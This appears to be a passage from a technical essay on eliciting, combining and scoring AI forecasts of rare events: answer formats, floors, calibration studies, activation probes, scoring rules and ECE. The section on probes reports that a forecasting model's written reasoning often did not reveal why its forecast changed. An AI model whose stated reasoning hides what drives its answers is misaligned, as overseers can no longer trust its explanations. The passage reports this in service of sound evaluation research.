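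They also can't show whether the unit or the examples had the larger effect, because FRI changed both at once. Separate psychological experiments suggest that the unit matters by itself. People's estimates of unlikely hazards differed greatly between scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and showing them comparison risks did not reduce the difference.

As of the 2024 interview, FRI had not repeated the exercise with superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, replying to a reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible than the public, since most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but they could be less susceptible and still give much lower numbers. Even a thousandfold drop would turn the superforecasters' 1% into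 1 in 100,000.

There seems to be no published test of the same effect on AI systems. The closest is *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), which gives a model a high or low number before asking it to estimate a quantity and measures how far the number pulls the estimate:

Anchoring index = [log(estimate after high number) − log(estimate after low number)] / [log(high number) − log(low number)]

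An index of 0 means the numbers had no effect, and 1 means the estimate moved in full proportion to them. The high number is 1.5 times the true value and the low one is the true value divided by 1.5, so they differ by a factor of only 2.25, whereas FRI's examples covered a factor of at least five million. Another experiment in the paper presents base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% either as probabilities or as counts out of 10,000, which changes the units in the question but not in the answer.

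A direct test would take little effort. An evaluator could take questions with small reference probabilities, ask for each answer as a percentage and as "1 in n", with and without examples, and compare the accuracy of the four versions. Until someone runs this test, "1 in n" is probably the best default for rare outcomes, because it has no built-in lower limit and makes a misplaced decimal point less likely. Evaluators would still be wise to ask for a percentage in a separate conversation, and to put little trust in either answer if the two differ by a factor of a thousand.

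### Setting the floor

A floor of 0.001, like the one in the training study described earlier, turns beliefs of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ into the same answer, and the difference can't be recovered from the answers later. Over 10,000 banks, the first belief implies an expected ten failures, while the second implies about a 1-in-100 chance of even one.

The floor on stated probabilities should be well below the smallest probability that would affect a decision. If a regulator would treat 1 in 10,000 differently from 1 in 100,000, a floor of 1 in a million leaves some margin below both. Even if the scoring program needs a floor, the evaluator should keep the original answers. A floor can also change which answer earns the best expected score. A ceiling causes the same problem for high confidence, because a system that can't state a probability above 99.9% can't report an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

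A low floor lets a system state very small probabilities but doesn't make them meaningful, since the system can print "1 in 80 million" as easily as "1 in 80". FRI and Morris treat it as an open question whether even good forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, and propose testing this in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are available.

### How current models use the scale

Three recent studies examine the confidence models report in their answers when asked. None of them tests forecasts of rare events. The closest equivalent is a wrong answer to which the model assigned near-certain confidence.

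LifeEval is the most useful here because it has reference probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their study, committing to their main analyses in advance. They told 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a person's sex and minimum age, and asked for a guess at the age of death and the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. To calculate the correct chance for any guess from US life tables, one multiplies the chance of surviving to each age in the window by the chance of dying at that age, then adds up the results.

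With the one-year margin, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Across LifeEval and five other question sets, their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. Their confidence was too high on hard questions and often too low on easy ones.

Some models' stated confidence hardly changed with question difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew as LifeEval questions became harder. A model that always states the same confidence would have a slope of about 1, because its overconfidence grows as its accuracy falls. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, compared with 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average expected calibration error of 0.037, and the six others averaged 0.150.

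The models also tended to give round numbers. Claude Haiku 3, GPT-4o and two others rounded every answer on LifeEval, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rounded only 18% of its answers. Rounding does little harm when the true probability is 57%, but it could easily turn 0.2% into 0 or 1%.

LifeEval's hardest questions still had true probabilities of around 10%. Life tables could support a much more demanding test with smaller probabilities, such as the chance that a ten-year-old dies within a year, which is far below 1 in 1,000.

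ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), covers 15 somewhat newer models. Each model chooses one of four answers and rates its confidence in that choice from 0 to 100. Because the model is rating its preferred answer out of four, it rarely has reason to go below 25, so the test provides little evidence about small probabilities. Some questions have answers the model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

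Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, almost the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence, whereas the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, nearly always stated a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, a bunching on a few values called *saturation*.

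*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) reports a more extreme case in the on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers. On factual questions, the model's confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, but only about 29% of its answers were right. Its AUC was 0.471, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The three other small models in the audit had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

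Larger models have this problem too, as the earlier GPT-5.6-sol results show. A saturated scale is particularly unhelpful for rare outcomes. If a model reports 99% confidence whether its chance of error is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, adding decimal places to the answer format won't recover the difference, but asking it to weigh rival claims against each other might.

### Asking repeatedly and combining the answers

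Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different probabilities. Asking several times shows how much they vary. Each attempt should start a new conversation so that the model doesn't repeat its previous number. It also helps to vary the wording and any examples. Averaging more answers reduces the random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

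Disagreement between attempts can also be a sign that an answer is wrong. Pandey and colleagues sampled Apple's model five times on each question and used the agreement between its answers as a measure of confidence. This gave an AUC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on school mathematics, compared with 0.529 and 0.519 for the model's stated confidence. When they had the model abstain on questions where its answers disagreed, accuracy on the remaining questions rose from 43% to 83%.

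Agreement among repeated answers can't replace a stated probability for rare outcomes. Five identical answers don't distinguish an error rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000, and a model can give the same wrong answer five times. The evaluator needs to collect a probability on each attempt and combine them.

The method of combining them can matter enormously. Suppose a system answers 10⁻² once and 10⁻⁶ once:

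Arithmetic mean = (10⁻² + 10⁻⁶) / 2 ≈ 0.005

Geometric mean = √(10⁻² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁴

The arithmetic mean is 50 times the geometric mean. It almost ignores the smaller answer, and replacing 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻¹² would barely change it.

The arithmetic mean is right if the answers reflect two equally likely pictures of the world. For example, the bank might be hiding large losses, which would make its chance of failing 1 in 100, or it might be sound, which would make the chance 1 in a million. The overall chance is the average of the two, about 1 in 200, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the bank is hiding losses.

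The geometric mean makes sense if the answers are noisy versions of a single estimate, as they may be. If the system's underlying estimate is 10⁻⁴, and its answers are as likely to be 100 times too high as 100 times too low, the geometric mean recovers the estimate while the arithmetic mean is too high. The explanations given with the answers may help in choosing between the two means. If the explanation for the high answer includes a specific danger that is missing from the explanation for the low one, the arithmetic mean is safer. The geometric mean makes more sense if the reasons are the same and only the numbers differ.

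Geometric means have two technical drawbacks. The less important one is that the results for "yes" and "no" don't quite add up to 1 (here the sum is 0.9951). Taking the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and converting back to a probability solves this, and gives 0.0001005 for "yes", almost the same as before.

Answers of zero cause more trouble, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of FRI's tournament, left out the zeros, which made up about 3% to 6% of the answers and came mostly from superforecasters. This avoids a mean of zero but discards the lowest estimates. Replacing zeros with a small positive floor is no better, because the result then depends largely on the floor. With answers of 10⁻² and 0, a floor of 10⁻⁶ gives a geometric mean of 10⁻⁴, and a floor of 10⁻¹² gives 10⁻⁷. It would be better to ask again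 for a number above zero.

The median avoids most of these problems, and one absurd answer can't move it far. But if the answers fall into two clusters, the median lands in the larger one, and one more answer can shift it by several powers of ten. The evaluator should choose a method before seeing the outcomes and report the individual answers as well.

A model can also give several estimates in one reply. One version of the question in *Hearsay or Fact?* asks for five probabilities with weights that add up to 1. A system could then give 90% weight to 1 in a million and 10% weight to 1 in 100, which combine to about 1 in 1,000. This format shows the uncertainty and fits the arithmetic mean naturally, but as the title of *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* indicates, asking for several estimates doesn't reliably remove bias.

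### Reading a probability from the model's activations

Instead of asking for a number, researchers can try to extract one from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a question. They do this with a *probe*, a small statistical model that they train on questions with known outcomes. In its simplest form, a probe calculates:

log(q / (1 − q)) = w·h + b

Here, h is the list of activations, q is the resulting probability, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

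Researchers trained more elaborate probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model fine-tuned for forecasting, and got substantially better calibration. The result also held for GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. When they removed influential sources from the prompt, the model's forecast often changed but its written reasoning did not, so someone reading the reasoning could not have seen why the forecast changed. The probes tracked these changes much better than the written reasoning did, predicting their direction in 84% of cases.

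The same work found that the forecast was largely set before the model began to write out its reasoning. A persuasive explanation for a 1-in-1,000 forecast may therefore have little to do with how the model arrived at the number.

Probes avoid the quirks of answer formats, but they need access to activations, which companies often don't provide for their commercial models. A probe is also a separate forecaster that learns from outcomes, so its output isn't necessarily what the model believes. For rare outcomes, the bigger obstacle is the training data. In the formula above, a probability of 10⁻³ corresponds to a value of about −6.9, and 10⁻⁶ to about −13.8. A training set of a few thousand questions will contain hardly any events at either level, so the probe has almost no data for learning the difference. Some activations will still make it output a very small probability, but that probability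 will be an extrapolation from much more common events.

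## Choosing a scoring rule for small probabilities

Under every strictly proper scoring rule, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize wrong reports, and for small probabilities this difference can change which of two systems scores better. Machete (2011) notes that honest experts still differ from one another and from the ideal, and cites the statistician Leonard Savage's advice to choose between scoring rules based on how real forecasters fall short. For rare outcomes, the usual failures are probabilities that are ten or a hundred times too high or too low, and reports of exactly zero.

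### What a tenfold error costs

The *expected extra loss* of a wrong report is its expected score minus the expected score of the true probability. With p as the true probability and q as the stated one, the extra loss under the Brier score is (q − p)², as derived earlier. The expected log score is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), using natural logarithms. Subtracting the same expression with p in place of q gives:

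Extra log loss = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

When p and q are both small, this is very nearly p(r − 1 − log r), where r is the ratio q/p. The log score therefore depends on how many times too high or too low the report is, while the Brier score depends on the difference between q and p. The table illustrates this for an event with a true probability of 0.001.

| Stated probability | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
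|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00000098 | 0.0036 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes the tenfold overestimate 100 times as much as the tenfold underestimate, and the log score penalizes it about 4.8 times as much. The Brier score is also nearly the same whether a system states 1 in 10,000 or zero.

The log score is known for penalizing underestimates heavily, but it penalizes the overestimate more here because the large penalties for underestimating apply only to the few events that happen. On the 10,000 questions from the first section, a system that states 0.01 instead of 0.001 loses an extra 0.009 on each of the 9,990 or so events that don't happen, about 90 in all. It gains back 2.3 on each of the ten that do, for a net loss of about 67. A system that states 0.0001 loses 2.3 on each of the ten events, or 23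 in all, and gains back about 9 on the non-events, for a net loss of 14.

Under either of the two standard rules, a system that habitually understates small risks tenfold will therefore usually outscore one that overstates them tenfold. This is a drawback if the evaluator is mainly worried about false reassurance.

In *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes*, Madeka (2017) gives an example with a less rare event, one that has a 1-in-10 chance of happening each day. For 100 days, one forecaster always states 0 and another always states 1/4. Their expected extra Brier losses are 1 and 2.25, so the forecaster who calls a fairly common event impossible scores better. Under the log score, the extra loss is infinite for the forecaster who states 0 and about 7.2 for the one who states 1/4.

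### Scoring rules as weights on decisions

*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) explains where these differences come from. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of simpler losses, each of which grades a yes-or-no decision.

Suppose a bank regulator can prevent the damage from a bank's failure by stepping in early, and stepping in costs a fraction t of that damage. The regulator should step in whenever the probability of failure is above t. If the true probability is 0.001 but an AI system outputs 0.01, a regulator with t = 0.005 will step in when they shouldn't. As fractions of the damage, they pay 0.005 to avoid an expected loss of 0.001, wasting 0.004. Regulators with thresholds below 0.001 or above 0.01 make the right decision despite the error.

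In general, the wrong report misleads everyone whose threshold lies between p and q, and each of them wastes the distance between t and p. Adding up the waste, with a weight w(t) for each threshold, gives:

Expected extra loss = ∫ (t − p) w(t) dt, from t = p to t = q

If q is below p, the integral runs backwards and is still positive. Choosing a scoring rule means choosing w, the weight given to decisions at each threshold.

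The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. Decisions with thresholds below 1 in 100 therefore get only 1% of the total weight, although only those decisions can depend on whether a probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The log score weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is close to 1/t near zero. It therefore gives thresholds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 about as much weight as those between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

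Near zero, both rules belong to a family with weights of the form t^(−a), where increasing a puts more weight on the smallest thresholds.

| a | Rule | Cost of a tenfold overestimate to a tenfold underestimate | Cost of a tenfold error at 1 in a million, relative to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier score | 100 to 1 | 1/1,000,000 |
| 1 | Log score (near zero) | 4.8 to 1 | 1/1,000 |
| 1.5 | No common name | 1 to 1 | about 1/32 |
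| 2 | Itakura-Saito loss | 1 to 4.8 | the same |

The penalty for a given relative error is proportional to p^(2−a), which gives the last column. At a = 2, the penalty depends only on the ratio between report and truth. It is then the *Itakura-Saito loss*, p/q − log(p/q) − 1, which Wu and Hilton used to grade their estimates of rare model outputs.

Weather forecasters face the same problem. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event can be justified when missing it would have serious consequences, as with fog at airports, but that squared-error scores penalize this heavily. It suggests that a score such as the hit rate may be more useful, but a forecaster can get a perfect hit rate by predicting fog every day. A better solution is to have the forecaster report their honest probability,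 let the airport act on it at a low threshold, and use a scoring rule that gives low thresholds plenty of weight.

### Scoring against a reference probability

An evaluator who has a reference probability can use it as p and compute the extra loss directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a loss of this kind, the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*. "Bregman" refers to a class of functions that measure how far an estimate is from the truth. The loss uses the t^(−a) weights with two changes.

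The first change deals with estimates of zero, which have an infinite loss if a is 1 or more. The paper replaces t^(−a) with (t + ε)^(−a), where ε is a tiny positive number. This keeps the weight and the loss finite at zero, and the best report is still the true probability. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests setting ε to 1% of the smallest true probability, divided by the largest error factor of interest. For probabilities down to 1 in a billion and errors of up to a thousandfold, ε would be 10⁻¹⁴.

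The second change stops the more common events from dominating the average. With a = 1.5, the same relative error adds 100 times as much to the loss at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in a billion. The paper multiplies each loss by p^(a−2), which cancels this difference. An optional further factor of p^(−γ) gives rarer events more weight. With γ = 1, an event ten times as rare counts ten times as much.

The paper points out that these multipliers create no incentive to misstate a probability, because they depend on the true probability and not on the estimate. That holds if the estimator can know the true probability, but an AI forecaster is often unsure of it, and the multipliers can then reward misstatement. Suppose a system thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Its overall probability is about 0.005. But with a = 1.5 and the multiplier p^(−0.5), it gets the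 best expected score by stating 0.0001, because the multiplier makes the 1-in-a-million case count 100 times as much. With a = 2 and γ = 0, the multiplier is 1 and this incentive disappears, which is a good reason to prefer that setting for grading forecasters.

Squaring the difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the true value is simpler but has the same defect, and in this example the best report is again 0.0001. The score is also infinite when the estimate is zero.

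### When the penalty decides the winner

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* used its loss to score the methods described earlier for estimating how often a model outputs a rare token. These include the paper's own multilevel splitting method and Wu and Hilton's method, which fits a distribution to the model's activations. The table gives each method's average loss over eight kinds of input, with γ = 0.

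| Language model | Fitted distribution, a = 1.5 | Splitting, a = 1.5 | Fitted distribution, a = 2 | Splitting, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Two layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

With a = 1.5, splitting is clearly better on two of the models and about equal on the third. With a = 2, the fitted distribution is much better on all three. The two comparisons use the same estimates and differ only in the penalty.

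The fitted distribution usually gives estimates that are too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting is more accurate overall, but some of its estimates are far too low. At a = 2, a thousandfold underestimate gives a loss of about 992. A thousandfold overestimate gives only 5.9, which is less than the 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate. A few very low estimates can therefore make the average loss high even when the other estimates are good.

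Both results are correct. Someone checking whether a model is safe to release may well want the method that rarely misses a danger, but someone who has to investigate every alarm may not. Reporting only one of the two settings hides this choice from the reader.

The reference probabilities also limit the comparison, because the rarest tokens appeared only about four times in the runs used to estimate those probabilities. After the researchers removed tokens with fewer than 20 appearances, splitting no longer beat the fitted distribution on every model at a = 1.5. Raising γ puts the most weight on the rarest tokens, whose true probabilities are least certain.

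The loss for an estimate of zero depends heavily on the shift, ε. At a = 2, it is roughly p/ε. With the shift used in the experiment (3.3 × 10⁻¹³), an estimate of zero for a 1-in-10-million event has a loss of about 300,000, and a shift ten times as large would reduce this to about 30,000. The importance sampling methods often returned zero, so their average losses were in the tens or hundreds of thousands. The comparison between splitting and the fitted distribution was much less sensitive to the shift, and its result held over nearly all of a ten-thousandfold range.

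The paper suggests values of *a* between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. At *a* = 3, a tenfold underestimate is penalized 100 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, while the Brier score has the same ratio in the opposite direction. At *a* = 6, the underestimate is penalized about 350,000 times as heavily, and it's hard to think of an audit in which that would be reasonable. The paper also describes how an evaluator can decide how much more heavily to penalize an underestimate of a given size than the matching overestimate, and then solve for *a*.

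### Scoring from outcomes alone

The a = 2 rule still works in principle without a reference probability. Its score is log q if the event doesn't happen and log q + 1/q if it does, and the expected score is lowest when q = p.

The 1/q term is a problem because it can make the average score depend almost entirely on whether a single event occurs. If a system correctly gives each of 10,000 independent events a probability of 1 in a million, there is a 99% chance that none of them happens. If one does, it adds a million to the total and 100 to the average. Under the log score, the same event adds about 14 to the total and 0.0014 to the average.

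A second example compares how often each rule picks the wrong system. One system gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 for each of 10,000 independent questions, the other gives 1 in 10,000 for each, and one of them is exactly right. The lower forecast wins if five or fewer events happen under the Brier score, three or fewer under the log score, and two or fewer under the a = 2 rule. The expected number of events is ten if the higher forecast is right and one if the lower forecast is right, so each rule's chance of a mistake can be calculated from its threshold.

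| Scoring rule | Chance of picking the wrong system if the truth is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of picking the wrong system if the truth is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 6.7% | 0.06% |
| Log score | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| a = 2 rule | 0.3% | 8.0% |

The Brier score tends to wrongly favour the system that understates the risk, and the a = 2 rule tends to wrongly favour the one that overstates it. The log score has the lowest total of the two error rates that any method of picking a winner from the outcomes could achieve. This is because the difference between two systems' total log scores is the logarithm of the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the actual outcomes were according to one system than the other.

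Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, reached a similar conclusion on broader grounds. The quadratic (Brier) score and the spherical score, which is also strictly proper, both ranked forecasters poorly compared with the log score.

### Is the log score too sensitive?

Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, argues from first principles that the log score is the only acceptable measure of a weather forecast's quality. He requires a measure to be additive, local (dependent only on the probability the forecast gave to the observed outcome), and strictly proper, and only the log score meets all three requirements.

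A run of coin tosses illustrates additivity. The probability of twenty heads is the product of the probabilities for the separate tosses, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the evaluator gets the same total from one forecast of the whole run as from twenty forecasts of single tosses. Locality means that a forecaster's score depends only on the probability they gave to what happened, not on how they divided the rest among the other outcomes. The probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no", so locality restricts the choice of scoring rule only when a question has more than two possible outcomes, or when the evaluator treats a whole set of questions as one joint outcome.

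Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, used the same style of argument to defend the quadratic rule instead of the log score. He wanted to compare theories that predict the results of experiments, and showed that the quadratic rule is the only one, apart from rescaled versions, that satisfies four desirable properties. He objected that the log score is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities.

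The objection is a strong one. Suppose one system gives an event a probability of 1 in a million, another gives it 1 in a billion, and the event happens. Their Brier scores differ by only about 0.000002, but their log scores differ by 6.9. That is about the total expected penalty for stating 1 in 100 on a thousand questions where the true probability is 1 in 1,000. If neither system can distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, the log score lets a nearly meaningless difference on one event outweigh a thousand informative forecasts.

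The Brier score addresses Selten's objection, but it is also insensitive to differences that matter. To the regulator, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are very different risks. Selten's objection concerns probabilities too small for anyone to estimate well, and an evaluator can make the log score less sensitive in that range while leaving it unchanged elsewhere.

### Stated zeros and floors

If a system gives an event a probability of zero and the event happens, the log score is infinite, and so is the system's average, however good its other forecasts are. The average therefore can't distinguish between two systems that have each made this mistake once, even if their other forecasts are very different. One could still defend the infinite penalty, because the system claimed the event was impossible and was wrong.

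Rounding also produces zeros. Madeka recounts that before the 2016 US presidential election, FiveThirtyEight's Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning, while Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium gave her more than 99.999%. When Clinton lost, Wang's Brier score was almost 1, only about twice Silver's 0.49, but his log score was at least 11.5, compared with Silver's 1.2. Madeka's comparison used published probabilities of 100% for the Princeton forecast, which makes its log score infinite.

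The usual remedy is *clipping*, which scores every report below a floor as if it were at the floor. With a floor of 0.001, the log score can never exceed 6.9. But clipping also removes any reason to state a probability below the floor, because every such report gets the same score as the floor itself. On the 10,000 questions, a system that always states 0 would tie with the one that correctly states 0.001.

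Adding a small amount to every stated probability before scoring is worse, because it rewards a system for understating its estimates. If the evaluator adds 0.001 to each stated probability, a system that estimates 0.003 gets its best expected score by stating 0.002.

The shift from the Shifted-Power Bregman loss avoids both problems, because it changes the weights and leaves the reports alone. It works with outcomes as well as with reference probabilities. Setting a = 1 gives a rule that behaves like the log score for probabilities well above ε:

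Score if the event happens = (1 + ε) log((1 + ε)/(q + ε)) − (1 − q)

Score if it does not = q − ε log(1 + q/ε)

With ε set to 1 in a million, the penalty if the event happens is about 12.8 for a stated probability of zero and about 5.9 for a stated 1 in 1,000. The rule is still strictly proper, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 10 million gets a slightly better expected score by stating it than by stating zero. Differences between probabilities far below ε barely affect the score, which largely answers Selten's objection. No published evaluation of AI forecasts seems to use this version yet.

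### One model trained under five rules

Developers can also use a scoring rule as the reward when they train a forecaster. The most direct evidence on this comes from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, mentioned earlier, which compared five rewards for training OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The model wrote eight forecasts for each question, and training made it more likely to produce those that scored above the average of the eight. The rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores, plus two rules whose weights follow bell-like beta curves. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to thresholds around 1 in 8, and Beta(8,8) to those around 1 in 2.

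The table shows the results on 965 test questions. Lower is better except for the AUC.

| Training reward | Log score | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (original model) | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

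All five rewards improved the model's Brier score by more than chance would easily explain. The differences between the rewards are less certain, because each row comes from a single training run, or *seed*, and training involves a lot of randomness. The researchers later trained three models with the log reward and three with the Brier reward, and the Brier reward's small lead in Brier score and AUC disappeared. The log-trained models had an average Brier score of 0.1651, against 0.1662 for the Brier-trained ones, and both groups had an average AUC of 0.7395. The log reward kept its advantage in average ECE, 0.043 against 0.066.

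The runs also used different amounts of computation, because answers averaged 363 tokens under the spherical reward and 2,692 under Beta(8,8).

The study is weaker evidence about rare outcomes than it may appear, because its questions were mostly about ordinary events and its floor of 0.001 applied to all five rewards. Beta(2,8) gives a weight that falls to zero as the threshold does, and at thresholds below about 1.5% it gives decisions even less weight than the Brier score does, so it is less suited to unlikely events than it may look. Of the five rules, only the log score gives extra weight to very small probabilities, and the floor removed much of that advantage.

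### Comparison with a constant forecast

Because raw scores depend so much on the base rate, evaluators need something to compare them with. The simplest standard is a forecaster that ignores the questions and always states the base rate. A *skill score* expresses the improvement over this standard as a fraction:

Skill = 1 − (system's average score / constant forecast's average score)

A skill score of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no improvement over giving every question the same baseline probability, and a negative score means the system did worse than that baseline.

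*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) made this comparison on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Six models were given only the question, with no news or web search. About half the questions resolved on or after 30 June 2025, which the study treated as too late for the models to have learned the answers in training. On those later questions, the constant forecast had a Brier score of about 0.216. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a skill of roughly 11% to 15%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, too close to the constant forecast to distinguish the two, and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B did worse than both, at 0.234.

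Newer models have since replaced these, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that internet access would probably have helped the models. But the comparison makes the result much easier to interpret. Always stating 50% earns a score of 0.25, and anyone who knows how often Polymarket questions resolve "yes" can get most of the improvement from there to 0.19.

The choice of score affects measured skill far more when the events are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 banks, 1,000 of them had a 0.91% chance of failing and the rest a 0.01% chance. A system that states these probabilities exactly has an expected skill, relative to stating 0.1% for every bank, of 0.7% under the Brier score and 23% under the log score. An evaluator who looked only at Brier skill could easily conclude that the system had learned almost nothing, even though it had sorted the banks perfectly into two groups with a 91-fold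 difference in risk.

The constant forecast causes problems when events are few. Li and colleagues calculated the base rate from the outcomes of the same questions, so the constant forecast relied slightly on hindsight. This hardly matters with over a thousand questions and a moderate base rate. But in a set of 200 questions about 1-in-1,000 events, most likely none of the events happen. The base rate is then zero, the constant forecast is perfect, and the skill formula divides by zero. For rare outcomes, it is safer to take the base rate from earlier data, such as the share of banks that failed in previous decades, and to fix it before the test begins.

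### Matching the rule to the purpose

The log score is the best default for comparing systems on rare real events, and the shifted version is a safeguard if any system might state a probability of zero. An evaluator who prefers clipping should list separately every event that happened after a system gave it a probability below the floor. The Brier score is a sound choice for ordinary questions, and its upper limit of 1 helps keep a few badly formatted answers from dominating the results. On rare outcomes, it mainly shows whether a system has grossly overestimated their probability.

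Reference probabilities allow a stricter test. The a = 2 loss treats a given relative error the same at every level of rarity and penalizes underestimates more, which suits most safety work. For estimation methods rather than forecasters, it makes sense to also report the a = 1.5 loss, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. Readers need to know if the two losses rank the methods differently.

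Sometimes a forecast informs a single decision with a known threshold. If a regulator will intervene only when the forecast probability is at least 1 in 10,000, the evaluator can score that decision directly, with a penalty of 0.0001 for each unnecessary intervention and 0.9999 for each failure the regulator could have prevented. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because any two forecasts on the same side of the threshold get the same score. It doesn't measure how useful the probabilities would be to someone with a different threshold.

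The log score with a floor far below 0.001 looks like the natural choice for training a forecaster that will face rare events, but no published comparison has tested it on such events. Whatever the purpose, the evaluator should choose the rule, the floor and the base rate before seeing any outcomes. With ten events in ten thousand questions, it is too easy to find a combination that favours a particular system.

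## Testing calibration when few events have occurred

An average score mixes calibration with discrimination and luck, so it can't show whether events that a system gives a 1 in 1,000 chance happen about that often. AI researchers usually test this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which barely changes when a small probability is off by a factor of ten. Comparing the number of events with the number the forecasts implied is simpler and much more informative, even if only three events happened, or none.

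### How a tenfold error passes for good calibration

Suppose a system correctly gives each of 1,000 independent events a probability of 1%. About ten will happen, but the count differs from ten by 2.5 on average, so the ECE averages about 0.0025 even though the system is perfectly calibrated. A second system gives each of the same events a probability of 0.1%. Its ECE is about 0.009, because its probabilities add up to one expected event and about ten happen. That ECE looks excellent compared with the 0.042 that GPT-5 scored in Prophet Arena, even though the second system's probabilities are ten times too low.

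The ECE is based on the difference between two probabilities, which is always small when both probabilities are small. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) compares a system that states 49% for events that happen 50% of the time with one that states 0.01% for events that happen 1% of the time. The differences are 0.01 and 0.0099, so the ECE rates the second system slightly better, even though it understates the probability by a factor of 100 and the first system is nearly right.

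Grouping forecasts can also hide calibration errors. The standard ECE uses groups of equal width, and opposite errors can cancel within the lowest group, which often runs from 0 to 10%. Suppose a system swaps the probabilities of two sets of 5,000 cases, giving 0.1% to those with a true probability of 1% and 1% to those with a true probability of 0.1%. It predicts 55 events in total and about 55 happen, so its ECE is only about 0.0006, all of it due to chance. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, grouping can hide calibration error but never add to it. In its test of an image classifier, the error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 groups, but finer groups showed that it was at least twice as large.

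With limited data, the ECE can also be too high, because it counts every gap that arises by chance as an error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. They recommend two corrections. A *debiased* estimator from weather forecasting estimates how much of each group's gap is due to chance and subtracts it. Their own *sweep* method puts equal numbers of forecasts in each group and adds groups as long as the observed frequency keeps rising from one group to the next. The debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models and the sweep method on miscalibrated ones.

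Neither correction solves the problem of scale, since forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% is a tenfold underestimate but a gap of only 0.009. The debiased estimator also calculates the effect of chance from the variation among a group's outcomes, so it subtracts nothing when the group has no events.

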